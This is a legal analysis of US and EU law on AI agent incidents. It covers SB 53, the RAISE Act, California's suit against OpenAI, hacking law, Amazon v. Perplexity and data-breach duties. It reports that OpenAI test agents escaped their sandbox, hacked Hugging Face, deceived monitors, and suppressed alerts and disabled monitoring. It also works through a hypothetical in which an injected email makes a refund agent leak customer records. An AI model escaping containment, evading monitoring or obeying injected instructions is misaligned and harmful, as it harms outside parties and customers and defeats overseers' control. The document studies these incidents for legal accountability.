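California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the public does not automatically learn of it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

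KQED's summary is slightly too narrow, because one category in the statute requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category excludes evaluations only if they were designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking skills within a closed environment, so California could argue that the exclusion does not cover escaping from that environment and deceiving OpenAI's monitors. It would still have to prove the deception and the materially greater risk of catastrophe.

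Without the exclusion, developers would have to report every instance of bad behaviour they deliberately provoke in tests, which would overwhelm the state with reports and discourage testing. But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. A legislature could keep the exclusion and still require a report whenever an agent affects an outsider's computers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers based much of the final version on SB 53, so the RAISE Act would not necessarily have covered the Hugging Face attack.

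### Attorneys general turn to older laws

Fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, responded to the attack by citing laws that apply to every business. They wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. A letter cannot compel a company to do any of this, but it is a warning of possible lawsuits, and a company that destroys evidence after receiving one risks penalties in court.

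California was not among the fifteen. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a separate investigation and sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. The suit's main claims are that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by the whole community.

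Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state still has to prove these allegations.

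OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office. The defence that others have the same problem resembles the tug owner's failed argument in *The T.J. Hooper*. It would also do little against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public.

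California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

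which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every misleading message that reached a consumer, the total could be enormous. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting misleading communications about its surgical mesh.

The outcome of the nuisance claim is less predictable. California courts have accepted such claims against manufacturers, including companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. But that paint was already in people's houses, whereas most of the public harm Bonta describes has not happened yet. The court would have to decide whether a company's internal tests can endanger the public enough to be a nuisance.

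### Hacking law when nobody intended the hack

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the Hugging Face attack would probably have been a criminal violation if a foreign state had deliberately carried it out.

OpenAI's case is harder because the law requires intent. The agents worked out how to enter Hugging Face's servers, but a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company intended the access, and carelessness in setting up a test would not be enough. Hacking law fits prompt injection better than it fits actions no one told an agent to take, because someone who plants instructions in an email to extract a shop's customer records clearly intends the result, even though the shop's own agent carries it out.

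### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Agents also enter websites at their users' request, sometimes against the site owner's wishes. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under computer hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction barring the agent from its site while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers within the meaning of those laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning as being that the user accesses the site by means of the agent. The judges added that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit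 development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The underlying lawsuit was not over, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August.

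The ruling concerned a temporary order and whether Amazon was likely to win under hacking laws. Rijo goes further than the ruling in concluding that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agents. Website owners may still have claims under other laws, such as for breach of contract. The court also did not order Amazon to admit agents, so the ruling does not give customers a right to use agents at a bank that blocks them.

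The reasoning fits an agent that does what its user asked, but it is harder to apply to one that exceeds the request or that an attacker has hijacked. If a hidden instruction led a shopping agent to open other customers' accounts, a court could hardly say that the user had chosen to access them.

### Federal consumer law and the fight over state laws

The FTC can act against unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2015, a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this power against the hotel company Wyndham, whose poor security had let hackers in three times. The same reasoning could apply to a company that gives an agent a credential with broad access and lets it receive emails from strangers. However,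 the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, so it usually orders the company to improve its security.

Some politicians want to replace state AI laws with a single federal approach. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also called for a proposed federal law that would override many of them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them.

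Even a federal law that overrode SB 53 might not affect California's suit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on laws that apply to every kind of business. Much would depend on how Congress worded the federal law. Support for state action also comes from both parties. Bonta is a Democrat, and the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI are Republicans.

### The refund agent leaks customer records

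Suppose a stranger's email gets the refund agent to send out the records of 2,000 customers, of whom 1,200 live in California and 800 in the EU. The records contain names, home addresses and purchases. An employee finds the message in the outbox at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The main notification duties would be these:

| Who must notify whom | Deadline | Law | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop notifies customers in California | 30 days after discovery, with limited exceptions | California Civil Code | Only if certain data leaked, such as a name with a card number and its security code |
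| Shop notifies California's attorney general | 15 days after telling customers | California Civil Code | If the shop has to notify more than 500 Californians |
| Supplier notifies the shop | Immediately after discovery | California Civil Code | If the supplier holds the shop's data and the leak includes the listed types |
| Shop notifies an EU data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | GDPR | Unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk |
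| Shop notifies customers in the EU | Without undue delay | GDPR | If the risk to them is high |
| Supplier notifies the shop | Without undue delay | GDPR | If the supplier handles the data for the shop |
| Supplier notifies ENISA and a national response team | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | CRA | If the agent is a covered product and the event is reportable |

The shop would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the European authority. It would also have to decide whether the risk to any customer was high. For most people, a leaked address and shopping list might be only a nuisance, but a customer hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger.

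The 1,200 Californians might never hear of the leak, because California's notification law covers only specified types of data, including social security numbers, medical information and usernames with passwords, but not a name with a home address. The United States has no general federal notification law. If the records had included card numbers and security codes, the shop would have had to tell the Californians within 30 days and send a copy of the notice to the attorney general.

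The customers' options for compensation also differ. Those in the EU can claim under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss, and fear that a stranger will misuse their data can be enough. Californians can claim fixed damages of roughly $100 to $800 per person when poor security exposes certain data, but only from businesses above a certain size. This right covers much the same types of data as the notification law. People whose addresses leaked would probably have to sue for negligence and prove a loss.

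The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only if the risk is high, according to CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus*. The dated steps in Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* show that this was still a proposal in July 2026. If it became law, the shop might not have to report a leak of ordinary addresses. The same package would create a single reporting point for data breaches and cybersecurity incidents. At present, a power company whose agent leaked customer data might have to report to one authority within 24 hours under NIS2, the EU's law on critical services, and to another within 72 hours under the GDPR.

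All of these deadlines depend on someone noticing the leak. If the employee had found the message in March instead of December, the 72 hours would have started in March. Not noticing is still risky for the shop, because a regulator could treat months without checking the logs as a security failure in itself.

Some harm would not have to be reported under these laws. If the email had caused only a wrongful $100 refund and exposed no personal data, the shop would have no data breach to report. The model's developer would have nothing to report under SB 53 either, because the refund would not be a critical safety incident. Other shops using the same agent could be open to the same attack. If the CRA applied, the supplier would have to tell affected users about the flaw, but if the agent ran purely as a web service, possibly nobody would have to warn the other shops.

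### Where responsibility falls between companies

Three companies may stand behind the refund agent: the developer of the model, the supplier that built the agent around it, and the shop that deployed it. Their main duties start at different times:

| Company | Duties in force by early December 2026 | Duties still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Article 55 for models with systemic risk; SB 53 reports | RAISE Act reports from January 2027 |
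| Agent supplier | CRA reports if the agent is a covered product; GDPR security if it handles personal data; design that lets people know they are dealing with AI | Liability for defective products marketed after 9 December 2026; CRA secure design from December 2027; Article 15 from December 2027 or August 2028 if the agent is high-risk |
| Shop | GDPR security and notification; California breach notification; consumer law | Duties for users of high-risk systems, if the agent's job changes |

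A company can have more than one role. A developer that sells a finished agent has the first two sets of duties, and a shop that builds its own agent on a rented model may have the last two.

After the leak, each company could blame another. The developer could say that no model resists every injection and that the supplier should have limited the agent's tools. The supplier could answer that it offered a restricted setting and that the shop chose instead to give the agent access to every record. The shop could reply that it had no way to inspect the model and that nobody had explained the risk.

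Under the GDPR, the customers in the EU can claim against the shop without first settling this argument. A supplier that handled their data may also be liable if it failed in its own duties. The shop could try to recover its costs from the supplier, but standard software contracts often cap what a supplier owes. If the cap was a year's fees of $3,000 and the leak cost $50,000, the shop would bear at least $47,000.

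For high-risk systems, the AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring component suppliers to give the system's provider the information and help it needs to comply, under a written agreement. The refund agent is not high-risk, so the shop would have no such right under the Act. Before signing the contract, it would have to negotiate for test results, records of the agent's actions and prompt warnings of new flaws.
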